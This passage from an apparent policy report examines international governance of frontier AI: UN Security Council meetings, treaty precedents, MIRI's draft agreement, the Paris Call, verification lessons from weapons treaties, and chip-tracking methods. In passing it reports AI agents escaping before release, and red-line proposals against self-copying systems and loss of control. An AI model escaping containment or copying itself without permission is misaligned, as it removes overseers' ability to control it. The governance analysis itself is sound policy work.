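Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of the requests. Bengio wanted countries to cooperate against catastrophic misuse, concentrated power and loss of control over AI. He asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He also called for governments to license frontier AI. He told ambassadors that the AI race was "the product of choices" by companies, although the companies say that competition prevents them from slowing down.

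Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for common standards for measuring what frontier models can do and how risky they are. He also wanted fast, accurate incident reports and secure channels for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts to warn each other of new threats. He said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe, but he did not say who should judge that evidence.

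Besides the ban on AI-made biological weapons, Amodei asked for ways to evaluate frontier models and verify that states keep their commitments. He also asked for global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and a notification system for incidents that matter to global security. The Associated Press report of the meeting, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026), describes the company leaders as pleading with the UN to regulate their technology somehow.

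Most of these requests do not depend on the Council. A resolution is a poor way to set technical standards, which need specialists and frequent revision. The company leaders also had less to lose from some of the proposals than it might appear. Anthropic says it already tests every model for dangerous biological capabilities, so requiring such tests would mostly affect its less careful competitors. Licensing would go further, because a government could refuse permission.

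All three wanted some form of incident reporting, and the Council could readily impose that. In Resolutions 1373 and 1540, it only called on governments to report, and those reports covered their laws, not accidents. In an AI resolution, it could use the binding verb "decides" to make each state collect incident reports from its developers and pass on the serious ones. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, went further and suggested requiring companies to share complete records of what their agents did. Those records would be much more useful to investigators than a company's summary, but they could also reveal secrets and weaknesses that an attacker might use.

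### The November debate and the missing text

The Council discussed technology again on 24 November 2026, in an open debate on resolving conflicts during rapid technological change. Xinhua reported that Secretary-General António Guterres told members they had a "special duty" to stop competition over new technologies from destabilising international peace. He said that armed groups as well as states could now use AI for targeting, that AI-generated falsehoods were undermining peace efforts, and that the rush for minerals to build AI was worsening tensions between countries. He also wanted the companies behind AI systems to be held accountable for them, as aircraft makers and drug companies are for their products.

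Neither the September briefing nor the November debate appears to have produced a resolution or an agreed statement. Press accounts of both describe only speeches. Barrot called the September meeting a first step towards regulation, which he said would take time.

Between the two meetings, on 18 November, an informal group of Council experts on technology, peace and security met for the first time, according to Global Issues. The Center on International Cooperation had listed the lack of regular technical advice as one of the Council's main weaknesses, but judged that the permanent members did not agree enough to create a formal body for AI. An informal group largely avoids that problem. It could help diplomats work out when an AI incident amounts to a threat to the peace, but only the Council can make that finding or order anyone to act on it.

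## Standalone treaties and declarations: routes, precedents and drafts for AI

Governments that cannot get a rule through the Security Council or any other existing body can write their own treaty. They have done so twice after a deadlock in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and some supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want to do it again. There are several draft treaties and a growing number of declarations on frontier AI. The only AI treaty that governments have finished is a Council of Europe convention, which deals mainly with human rights.

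### How governments left the CCW before

In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their protocol on mines but would not ban anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. That October, Canada hosted a meeting in Ottawa for governments that favoured a ban. On the last day, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked them to return by the end of 1997 to sign a treaty, although negotiations had not begun. Austria supplied the drafts, and governments discussed them in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels. Only governments that had endorsed the aim of a total ban could take full part in the final conference, in Oslo.

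At the Oslo negotiations, the United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea and a long transition period. In the CCW, these requests could have held up the text indefinitely. But the Oslo rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and the other governments refused the requests. The United States withdrew its proposals and did not sign.

Norway copied the method for cluster munitions ten years later. These weapons scatter many small bombs over a wide area, and the ones that fail to explode can kill civilians long afterwards. When the CCW's 2006 review conference declined to negotiate a ban, Norway called its own meeting, where 46 governments promised to finish a treaty by the end of 2008. They met in Lima, Vienna and Wellington before the final conference in Dublin.

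| | Landmines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Process launched | Ottawa, October 1996 | Oslo, February 2007 |
| Text adopted | Oslo, 18 September 1997 | Dublin, 30 May 2008 |
| States signing at the opening | 122 | 94 |
| Ratifications needed | 40 | 30 |
| In force | 1 March 1999 | 1 August 2010 |
| Large military powers outside | China, India, Russia, United States | China, India, Russia, United States |

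Neither process was hostile to the UN. In December 1996 the General Assembly urged states to pursue a landmine ban, by 156 votes to none with 10 abstentions. The Secretary-General keeps the official records of both treaties and convenes their parties' meetings. The organisers did avoid the consensus rule, mostly by choosing who took part.

The states that negotiated the cluster munitions treaty still made concessions to the United States, which did not take part. Several NATO members worried that they could not fight alongside American forces that used cluster munitions, so Article 21 allows joint operations with states outside the treaty. In the CCW, the United States and others tried to negotiate a weaker protocol that would have regulated the weapons. About fifty states rejected it in November 2011 because they thought it would legitimise weapons they had just banned. This time the CCW's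 consensus rule helped the supporters of a ban, because their objections were enough to block the protocol.

### Whether the powers outside changed their behaviour

Some evidence supports the campaigners' argument that a ban stigmatises a weapon even in states that reject it. More than fifty countries once produced anti-personnel mines, and by the early 2020s about a dozen still did or reserved the right to. The United States used cluster munitions heavily in Iraq in 2003, but in the decade after the 2008 treaty researchers confirmed only one American use, in Yemen in December 2009. Textron, the last American company making cluster bombs, stopped in 2016. It told investors that the political environment had made it difficult to get approval for foreign sales.

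It is hard to know how much of this to credit to the treaties. The American ban on exporting mines dates from 1992, five years before the landmine treaty, so the treaty cannot have caused it. The same public pressure probably produced both. Armies may also have lost interest in cluster bombs because precision weapons worked better.

The restraint was weakest when a state thought it needed the weapon. India laid about two million mines along its border with Pakistan during the crisis of 2001 and 2002. Russia has used anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions extensively in Ukraine since 2022. The United States began sending Ukraine cluster shells in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024, which ended much of the restraint that campaigners had pointed to.

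### The withdrawals since 2025

Supporters of the cluster munitions and landmine treaties can no longer say that no member has ever left. Lithuania's withdrawal from the cluster munitions treaty took effect in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty on 27 December 2025, followed by Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. All five border Russia and said they needed every available means of defence.

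Ukraine could not leave the landmine treaty so easily. Under Article 20, a withdrawal takes effect after six months, but a state that is at war at that point remains bound until the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead. Campaigners objected that the treaty doesn't allow suspension.

These departures point to a difficulty in designing a treaty on autonomous weapons. Members of the landmine treaty promise "never under any circumstances" to use mines. A CCW protocol, by contrast, does not bind a state against an enemy that rejects the rules. The absolute promise is better for civilians and makes the norm much clearer, but the countries most afraid of invasion gave it up.

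Autonomous weapons would probably test it sooner than mines did. In Deen's report from the UN, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth calls drones "the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation" and attributes most of the year's casualties in Ukraine to them. Most of those drones still have human pilots, but jamming gives both sides a reason to let drones finish attacks by themselves. By contrast, many armies had concluded by 1997 that they could do without anti-personnel mines.

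### Where a treaty on autonomous weapons could go now

Just before the November 2026 conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that inaction would leave civilians dangerously exposed. The conference ended without a treaty mandate, and Løvold expects supporters to leave the CCW. He quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, who called the outcome "an empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years.

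Other observers expect governments to wait. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the IAEA, told Deen that committed states are increasingly prepared to work outside the CCW if it remains blocked. He thinks whether they launch something like the Norwegian process depends on the results of the CCW's drafting in 2027 and 2028 and on whether the majority has the will to act.

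The states best placed to start are fairly easy to identify. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) lists Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as joint sponsors of the October proposal for negotiations. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand also belonged to the small group that steered the cluster munitions treaty, as did Peru. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, wrote the compromise mandate of fifteen negotiating days a year described in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). These governments know how to run such a process, but by early December none of them appears to have offered to host one.

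They could also ask the General Assembly to convene a conference, as it did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. That would open the talks to every UN member and use UN money and staff. But the organisers could not choose the participants, so opponents could attend and propose amendments. Human Rights Watch recommended both routes in 2022.

Starting a standalone process soon would save considerable time. The landmine process took about two and a half years from launch to entry into force, and the cluster munitions process took three and a half. At that pace, a process launched in January 2027 could produce a treaty in force between mid-2029 and mid-2030, compared with the second half of 2031 for a CCW protocol on the most favourable assumptions. Most of that advantage disappears if supporters wait for the CCW to finish in late 2028.

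Waiting still has some value. Governments that leave the CCW talks now give Russia and the United States an excuse to say that the majority never gave the compromise a chance. If a CCW text fails in 2028, hesitant states might join a standalone treaty, such as the European allies that want the United States to take part. But a weak CCW text might succeed, and countries could then adopt it instead of a ban. Fifty states could confidently block the weaker cluster munitions protocol in 2011 because they already had their own treaty.

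### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Eleven countries from outside the organisation also took part in the negotiations, including Canada, Israel, Japan and the United States.

Members must make sure AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their life cycle. They must provide for transparency and oversight, give people harmed by AI a way to complain, and assess risks before and during use. Under Article 16 they must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban, but the treaty doesn't name any.

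These duties apply fully to public authorities. For private companies, each member can either apply the treaty's principles directly or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. The European Union wanted the treaty to treat public and private bodies equally, but the United States and some others resisted. The compromise brought in more signatories but made the rules for AI developers much less uniform.

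The convention does very little as a peace norm. Article 3 excludes national defence. Members also need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, provided those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. Research on systems not yet available for use is exempt too, unless testing could interfere with human rights. A company could therefore train a dangerous frontier model, and the convention would not apply until the company tested the model on people or released it.

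The AI convention needs only five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members. More than a dozen countries and the European Union had signed it by the end of 2025, but none had ratified it, so it bound nobody for its first fifteen months. The landmine treaty collected forty ratifications and entered into force in the same length of time. The AI convention may be a lower priority because governments can regulate AI at home without it and campaigners have no single harm to focus on.

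Countries outside Europe can join the Council of Europe's AI convention, but a country that did not help negotiate it needs an invitation that every party has agreed to. That rule makes the convention a poor basis for a world agreement. China took no part in the talks, and Russia left the Council of Europe in 2022.

### A draft built around Washington and Beijing

The most detailed proposal for frontier AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Its 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. All countries could join, but the United States and China would run it.

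The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Further training of an existing model could use at most 10²³ operations. Some developers had already exceeded the 10²⁴ limit by 2025. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about four times that amount. As a precedent for setting limits below current levels, the draft cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required navies to scrap existing ships.

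MIRI's draft would require anyone who owns more than about sixteen top-end AI chips, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, to keep them in monitored facilities. The draft would also ban some AI research. MIRI accepts that such a ban would normally be a bad idea, but argues that limits on computing alone would not last.

An Executive Council of the United States and China would set policy and could later admit other members. Its main decisions would need consensus. A technical body under a director-general would track chips, review training plans and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, the director-general could change some limits immediately, but the changes would last only thirty days unless the council approved them.

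The draft would give two powers a veto, compared with five on the Security Council, and other countries would have little say. The agreement's own council could amend it for everybody by consensus, without each member's consent. A special inspection of a suspicious site would also need the council's consensus, so either power could apparently block an inspection of itself.

MIRI puts the agreement outside the UN because it wants the two countries with most of the frontier developers to make the decisions, and it argues that fewer decision-makers can change the rules faster as the technology changes. Another advantage, which the draft mentions only in passing, is that Taiwan could promise to follow the agreement and accept inspectors, as it already does with nuclear safeguards. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but is not a UN member.

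Canada began the landmine treaty process with willing countries and hoped to influence the great powers. MIRI would instead start with the two greatest powers and expect them to bring in everybody else. This makes sense for a technology that so few countries can develop, but it also means that the process can't begin until both governments want it.

That is the most obvious objection, and MIRI concedes in the draft that as of mid-2025 neither government was worried enough. It replies that leaders who understood the danger would find the political will, since no country would accept even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction. It also proposes building up in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. This is the stronger part of the reply, because governments could take the early steps for ordinary security reasons. The full agreement still depends on governments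 changing their minds, which drafting a treaty cannot make them do.

Article XII would let a party sabotage, seize or even bomb AI facilities, including those of countries that never joined, if there was credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. MIRI relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that right applies "if an armed attack occurs", and most lawyers would not call a training run an armed attack. The parties also cannot override the Charter or bind countries that never joined.

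MIRI argues that states will act in self-defence whatever a treaty says, so it is better to write down the conditions. Force would be a last resort after measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council, and the Executive Council would review each action afterwards. These rules might make the use of force more predictable, but they would not make it lawful. To use force lawfully, the parties would probably need the Security Council's authorisation, even though the agreement is designed to work outside the UN.

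### How countries would get out again

MIRI's draft differs most from earlier treaties in its withdrawal terms. A country could leave with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, which is standard wording in arms control. But during those months it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. If it later tried to build superintelligence, it would remain a possible target for attack. A government might reasonably hesitate to join on those terms.

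In a July 2026 paper, Finke asks how MIRI's computing limit should end. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed but a few weaker AI powers have not. After reviewing arms control and environmental treaties, Finke finds that none specifies the conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. They mostly cover one unhappy member leaving.

Finke judges possible ending conditions by four standards: whether they track the real level of risk, whether everyone can tell they have been met, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether similar conditions have worked before. A council of experts might track the risk best, but governments might disagree with its verdict, and fear of being overruled could keep them from joining. A fixed expiry date is much easier to check, but companies could spend the final years preparing to race and lobbying against an extension.

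The paper recommends that governments combine a fixed-term limit with an organisation, created at the start, that would spend the term working out the conditions for relaxing the limit. A country could still leave in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke bases that figure on the fastest recent construction of a frontier data centre, because signatories need time to respond if an outsider suddenly builds one.

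This is a more realistic offer to a doubtful government than MIRI's unlimited duration. But members would sign before knowing what they had to do to end the restrictions, and the new organisation would have to deal with that dispute. Finke treats the agreement as standalone and doesn't argue for or against the UN. He expects countries to comply mainly for the sake of their reputations, which is a weak incentive for a country that thinks it is about to win the race.

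### Red lines and a new institution

The Global Call for AI Red Lines proposed a much smaller task for governments. More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, launched it on 22 September 2025, as leaders gathered for the General Assembly. They wanted an international agreement by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do, with robust enforcement. The organisers suggested banning, among other things, AI control of nuclear launches, systems that copy themselves without permission, and AI help with weapons of mass destruction.

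The call leaves the choice of forum open. It asks governments to build on existing frameworks, and the organisers suggested starting negotiations through either a General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by willing countries. This flexibility suits a petition, since supporters who disagree about the UN can all sign it, but it leaves no government or UN body responsible for the next step.

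Critics can object that rivals will not accept binding limits on a technology they are competing over. The organisers reply that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on nuclear non-proliferation during the Cold War because both faced the danger. This precedent is reasonable for nuclear launches and biological weapons, where each power gains little from refusing. It is less convincing for self-copying systems, because nobody has agreed on how to test for them. No such agreement exists, less than four weeks before the deadline. Going further, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts have called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

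In September 2026 a group of leaders placed the next proposal within the UN. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and governments to share reports of serious accidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses a dangerous threshold. The twenty-two signatories represent twenty countries and the European Commission. They include the leaders of Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, but nobody from the five permanent members of the Security Council.

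That list does show that concern about frontier AI extends well beyond Europe and the countries with big AI companies. But the request is modest, since a government could "explore" an institution for years without offering it any powers. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed leaders' calls that week for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions given the urgency. In the leaders' defence, governments could put their requests on testing and accident reports into national law without waiting for a new institution.

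| Proposal | Core demand | Relation to the UN |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, 2025 | Cap on training and ban on superintelligence | Outside, with appeals to the Security Council |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025 | Agreed list of prohibited uses and behaviour | Either |
| Finke, 2026 | Cap for a fixed period, then conditions for relaxing it | Standalone; no position on the UN |
| A Call for Control, 2026 | New institution for standards and verification | Inside, created by UN members |

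### Declarations on military AI

Political declarations don't need ratification and can be ready within months. The main series on military AI began in February 2023 at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summit in The Hague, which the Netherlands and South Korea organised. About sixty countries, including China and the United States, endorsed its Call to Action. The document appealed broadly for responsible use and made very few requests specific enough for a defence ministry to fail to meet.

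The United States announced its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the same summit, and published the final text that November. It is more specific. Governments promise to review weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train operators, test systems throughout their lives and keep the ability to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. The February version also included a provision for human control over nuclear weapons decisions, but the final one left this out. Fifty-eight countries had endorsed the declaration by late 2024, but China, India and Russia had not.

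The commitment to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons reappeared in the Blueprint for Action at the second REAIM summit, held in Seoul in September 2024. Sixty-one countries, including the United States, endorsed the blueprint. China attended the summit but did not endorse it, although two months later it made a similar promise jointly with the United States. China may have objected less to the idea than to endorsing a document that others had written.

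Support fell sharply at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, which contained twenty principles, including human responsibility for AI weapons and clear chains of command. The endorsers included Canada, France, Germany, South Korea and the United Kingdom, but China and the United States declined.

| Declaration | Date | Endorsing states | United States | China | Russia |
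|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action | February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes | No |
| US-led declaration | November 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action | September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No | No |
| REAIM final document, A Coruña | February 2026 | 35 | No | No | No |
| Paris Call | November 2026 | 9 | No | No | No |

The numbers are not strictly comparable, because states were agreeing to different things and some texts stayed open for later endorsement. But the change in the American position shows how weakly a declaration binds a government. Poland had to give six months' notice to leave the landmine treaty, whereas the United States could leave the REAIM series by not endorsing the next text.

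These declarations have been useful mainly for bringing the subject to the UN. The Netherlands and South Korea took it from their summits to the General Assembly. Defence ministries that follow the American text will probably test their systems better. But nobody checks whether they do, and the countries that worry each other most are no longer endorsing the same documents.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, covers frontier models rather than weapons. Both governments and companies signed it, although companies do not normally become parties to treaties. About fifty people, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, joined the discussions hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

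Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed on the first day. All but France had also supported the September call for a new institution. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four civil society groups. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has a longer list, which adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI.

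China, the United States, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Most of the leaders behind the September call had not signed either, including those of Germany, Singapore and South Africa. The declaration was still open for signature, so this may not mean that they objected.

The developers' clearest promise is to have a way to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. That would be relevant to accidents like the escape of OpenAI's agents in July, which happened before any release. Developers also promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers, and all signatories agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a common format.

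Other promises are loosely worded. Developers will support outside testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in ways consistent with their existing practices, so a company that already chooses its own testers could keep doing so. The signatories recognise the value of sharing information about serious accidents, but they commit only to exploring whether a joint mechanism would help.

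Stanciuc's report points out that there are no shared limits on acceptable risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group that helped to organise the red lines campaign, complained that the call lacked enforcement power. The declaration requires "strict compliance" with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities. However, it gives Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI no new standard to meet at home, because their most important national authority is American and the United States did not sign.

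Published versions of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) differ on verification. The Élysée and Dutch versions call for immediate results in "risk management and verification", while the Canadian version calls for them only in risk management. Negotiators would have to settle this difference before anyone signed a treaty, but it has no legal consequences in a declaration, which is partly why governments and companies could agree on one so quickly.

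## How each option would be monitored and enforced

Governments can leave verification vague in a declaration like the Paris Call because nobody plans to punish a signatory that ignores it. But if an agreement limits what rivals may build, its members have to collect information about one another's conduct, judge whether someone has broken a rule, respond to the breach, and settle disputes about what the rule means.

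These four steps can fail separately. Suppose a satellite photographs a building with unusual cooling equipment in a country that has promised to declare all its data centres. Someone with authority still has to decide whether the building breaks the agreement, and other governments have to act on that decision. The accused government also needs a way to argue that the building is something else, such as a frozen-food warehouse.

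### What three weapons treaties supply

Governments have built very different systems for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

| Step | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting information | Regular inspections of declared material | Regular inspections, plus challenge inspections anywhere | Annual reports by members; no inspectors |
| Judging a breach | Board of 35 governments, by vote | Council of 41 governments or all members, by vote | Nobody within the treaty |
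| Responding | Loss of technical help; report to the Security Council | Loss of rights; referral to the Security Council | Complaint to the Security Council |
| Settling disputes | Arbitration on some questions | Talks, or the International Court of Justice if both sides agree | Consultation |

States that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors measure it, seal it, film it and compare the results with the country's records. If they find a problem, the agency's board votes on whether the country has failed to comply, and no government on the board has a veto. The board can withdraw technical help but depends on the Security Council for tougher measures. A country can take many disputes with the agency to arbitration, but not the board's finding that the agency cannot rule out a diversion of material.

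Inspectors who visit only declared sites can miss undeclared ones. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) write in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the International Atomic Energy Agency's early reliance on such visits contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s. The agency has since used a much broader range of information about each country.

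The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives inspectors stronger rights of access. Any member can ask the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to inspect any place in another member's territory, and the accused country cannot refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop this "challenge inspection" only if 31 of its 41 members vote to do so within twelve hours. The inspected country may cover sensitive equipment unrelated to chemicals, but it must give the inspectors access within 108 hours of their arrival.

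No government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. A government that requests one is accusing another of cheating, and it risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, as well as a retaliatory request. The rule may still have deterred some cheating. A similar rule for AI would probably deter less, because nerve agents can leave traces in soil for years, but a data centre operator could erase a forbidden model or send it abroad well within 108 hours.

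Syria tested the later steps. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for several chemical attacks, and in November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. In June 2018 the convention's members voted to let the OPCW identify attackers itself, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Because the treaty had its own organisation and majority voting, its members could restore a step that a veto had removed. But losing voting rights at the OPCW is a very small penalty for using sarin, and the members could not order sanctions without the Security Council.

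The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Governments later spent six years negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American biodefence laboratories and drug companies. AI developers and armed forces would raise the same objection about secrecy, with some reason, since a spy could steal a whole model by copying a file.

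### Iran, from the 2006 referral to the return of sanctions

Iran's case shows the nuclear system both working and failing. In 2006 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared activities, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work. Iran refused, and the Council imposed sanctions in a series of resolutions, with Russia and China voting in favour. Iran kept enriching uranium for years, but in 2015 it accepted tight limits and inspections in return for sanctions relief.

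The 2015 deal also included a way around the veto, known as snapback. If a party to the deal formally complained of a serious violation, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a new resolution to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore the sanctions but not to block their return.

The deal had no comparable remedy for Iran. President Donald Trump abandoned it in 2018, and Iran kept its commitments at first but later resumed prohibited activities (Davenport, 2025, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). No court had authority under the deal to rule on the American withdrawal. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice under a 1955 friendship treaty, and the United States then announced it was leaving that treaty too.

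On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance over uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. The Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* reports that France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered snapback, the process for restoring UN sanctions, on 28 August, citing "clear and deliberate" violations.

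Iran's supporters on the Security Council had two chances to stop UN sanctions from returning. On 19 September, only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to extend the sanctions relief. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a delay also got four votes, with nine against and two abstentions (FDD, *UN Security Council Rejects Late Effort to Extend Iran Sanctions 'Snapback' Deadline*, 2025). Six old resolutions took effect again that weekend, restoring an arms embargo, a ban on uranium enrichment, and asset freezes (Nichols, *UN Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme*, 2025).

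The penalty took effect on schedule, but it did not bring inspectors back to the sites that mattered most. The head of the IAEA (2025) told the board that by November 2025 they had returned to many undamaged facilities, but not to the bombed enrichment plants. The agency estimates that before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. It is unclear how much has survived, according to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post.

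That report, from 9 September 2026, covers the board's 23–3 vote, with 8 abstentions, to refer Iran to the Council again. The board had taken 15 months to go from finding a breach to reporting it. (The Arms Control Association dates the finding to June 2026, probably because the board passed another resolution that month.) The Council met on 27 October, but observers saw the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China could veto new sanctions, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

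Iran says the bombing made safe access impossible. Its ambassador to the agency argued in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), published by the Iranian state outlet Press TV, that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect. The argument is self-serving, since Iran had failed to explain the uranium traces long before the attacks. But the agency did know much more about the uranium before the attacks than it has known since. Military force can destroy the information an agreement depends on, which is a problem for any AI treaty that would allow members to bomb suspicious data centres.

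Snapback is the more useful precedent for AI because negotiators can neutralise the veto in advance, while everyone still wants a deal. However, they need the permanent members' consent, and the Iran arrangement was a one-off that was due to expire in October 2025.

### A simple model of compliance

A small calculation can show how the steps depend on one another. Suppose a government looks only at costs and benefits. It will keep an agreement if

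gain from cheating < chance of detection × chance of a response × penalty

The chance of a response is the chance that other governments punish a breach once they detect it. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any real country.

Suppose a government gains 3 units by cheating, the penalty is 10 units, and inspectors detect 80 per cent of breaches. If other governments respond to a quarter of detected breaches, the expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.25 × 10 = 2, which is less than the gain, so the government cheats. If they respond to half, the expected penalty rises to 4 and the government complies. The expected penalty equals the gain when the chance of a response is 37.5 per cent.

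Better inspection could not deter a breach in the first case. Even if inspectors caught every breach, a 0.25 chance of a response would make the expected penalty only 2.5. A country with a reliable ally among the permanent members might be in roughly this position.

The model also assumes that nobody punishes a government that keeps its promises, an assumption Iran would dispute after the United States reimposed sanctions in 2018. Let *f* be the chance that inspectors wrongly accuse a government that has complied. Compliant governments then also risk punishment, so the deterrent depends on the difference between the chance of detecting a real violation and *f*. With *f* at 0.2 and a response chance of 0.5, the deterrent falls from 4 to (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.5 × 10 = 3, which only equals the gain from cheating. False alarms can therefore undermine an agreement as badly as missed violations, so a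 fair way to settle disputes is worth paying for.

The calculation leaves out several other things. Governments may comply because they want the agreement to survive, or because their own laws require it. A company may break a rule without its government's knowledge. The chances of detection and response are also linked, since clear evidence makes a response more likely. For AI, the biggest omission may be timing. A sanction that takes two years to hurt will not deter a government that expects to have a decisive advantage within one year. And if the gain is larger than 10, even certain detection and a certain response would not be enough to deter it.

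### What inspectors could check for AI

For AI, most research on the first step concerns large clusters of specialised chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two tasks for inspectors. They would have to confirm that owners use their chips as declared, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres.

**Chip location.** Modern AI chips each carry a unique cryptographic key, so a chip can prove its identity when a server at a known place sends it a message. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is at most about 150 kilometres from the server. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, is developing such a system.

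Governments could probably have this method ready within about a year. It doesn't work while chips are in a crate or switched off. A slow reply also proves little, since the owner can delay it on purpose. A low-tech supplement would be to pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby embassy.

**Data centre inspections** can be done in person without new technology, but inspectors can be fooled. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme involved showing inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers, while one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. To detect such dummies, inspectors would have to switch the machines on. Video inspections are cheaper,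 but AI can now fake a live feed.

**Hidden data centres.** Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how small a data centre must be to escape outside detection. A site with about 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips draws 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. A hundred chips fit in a shipping container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that level.

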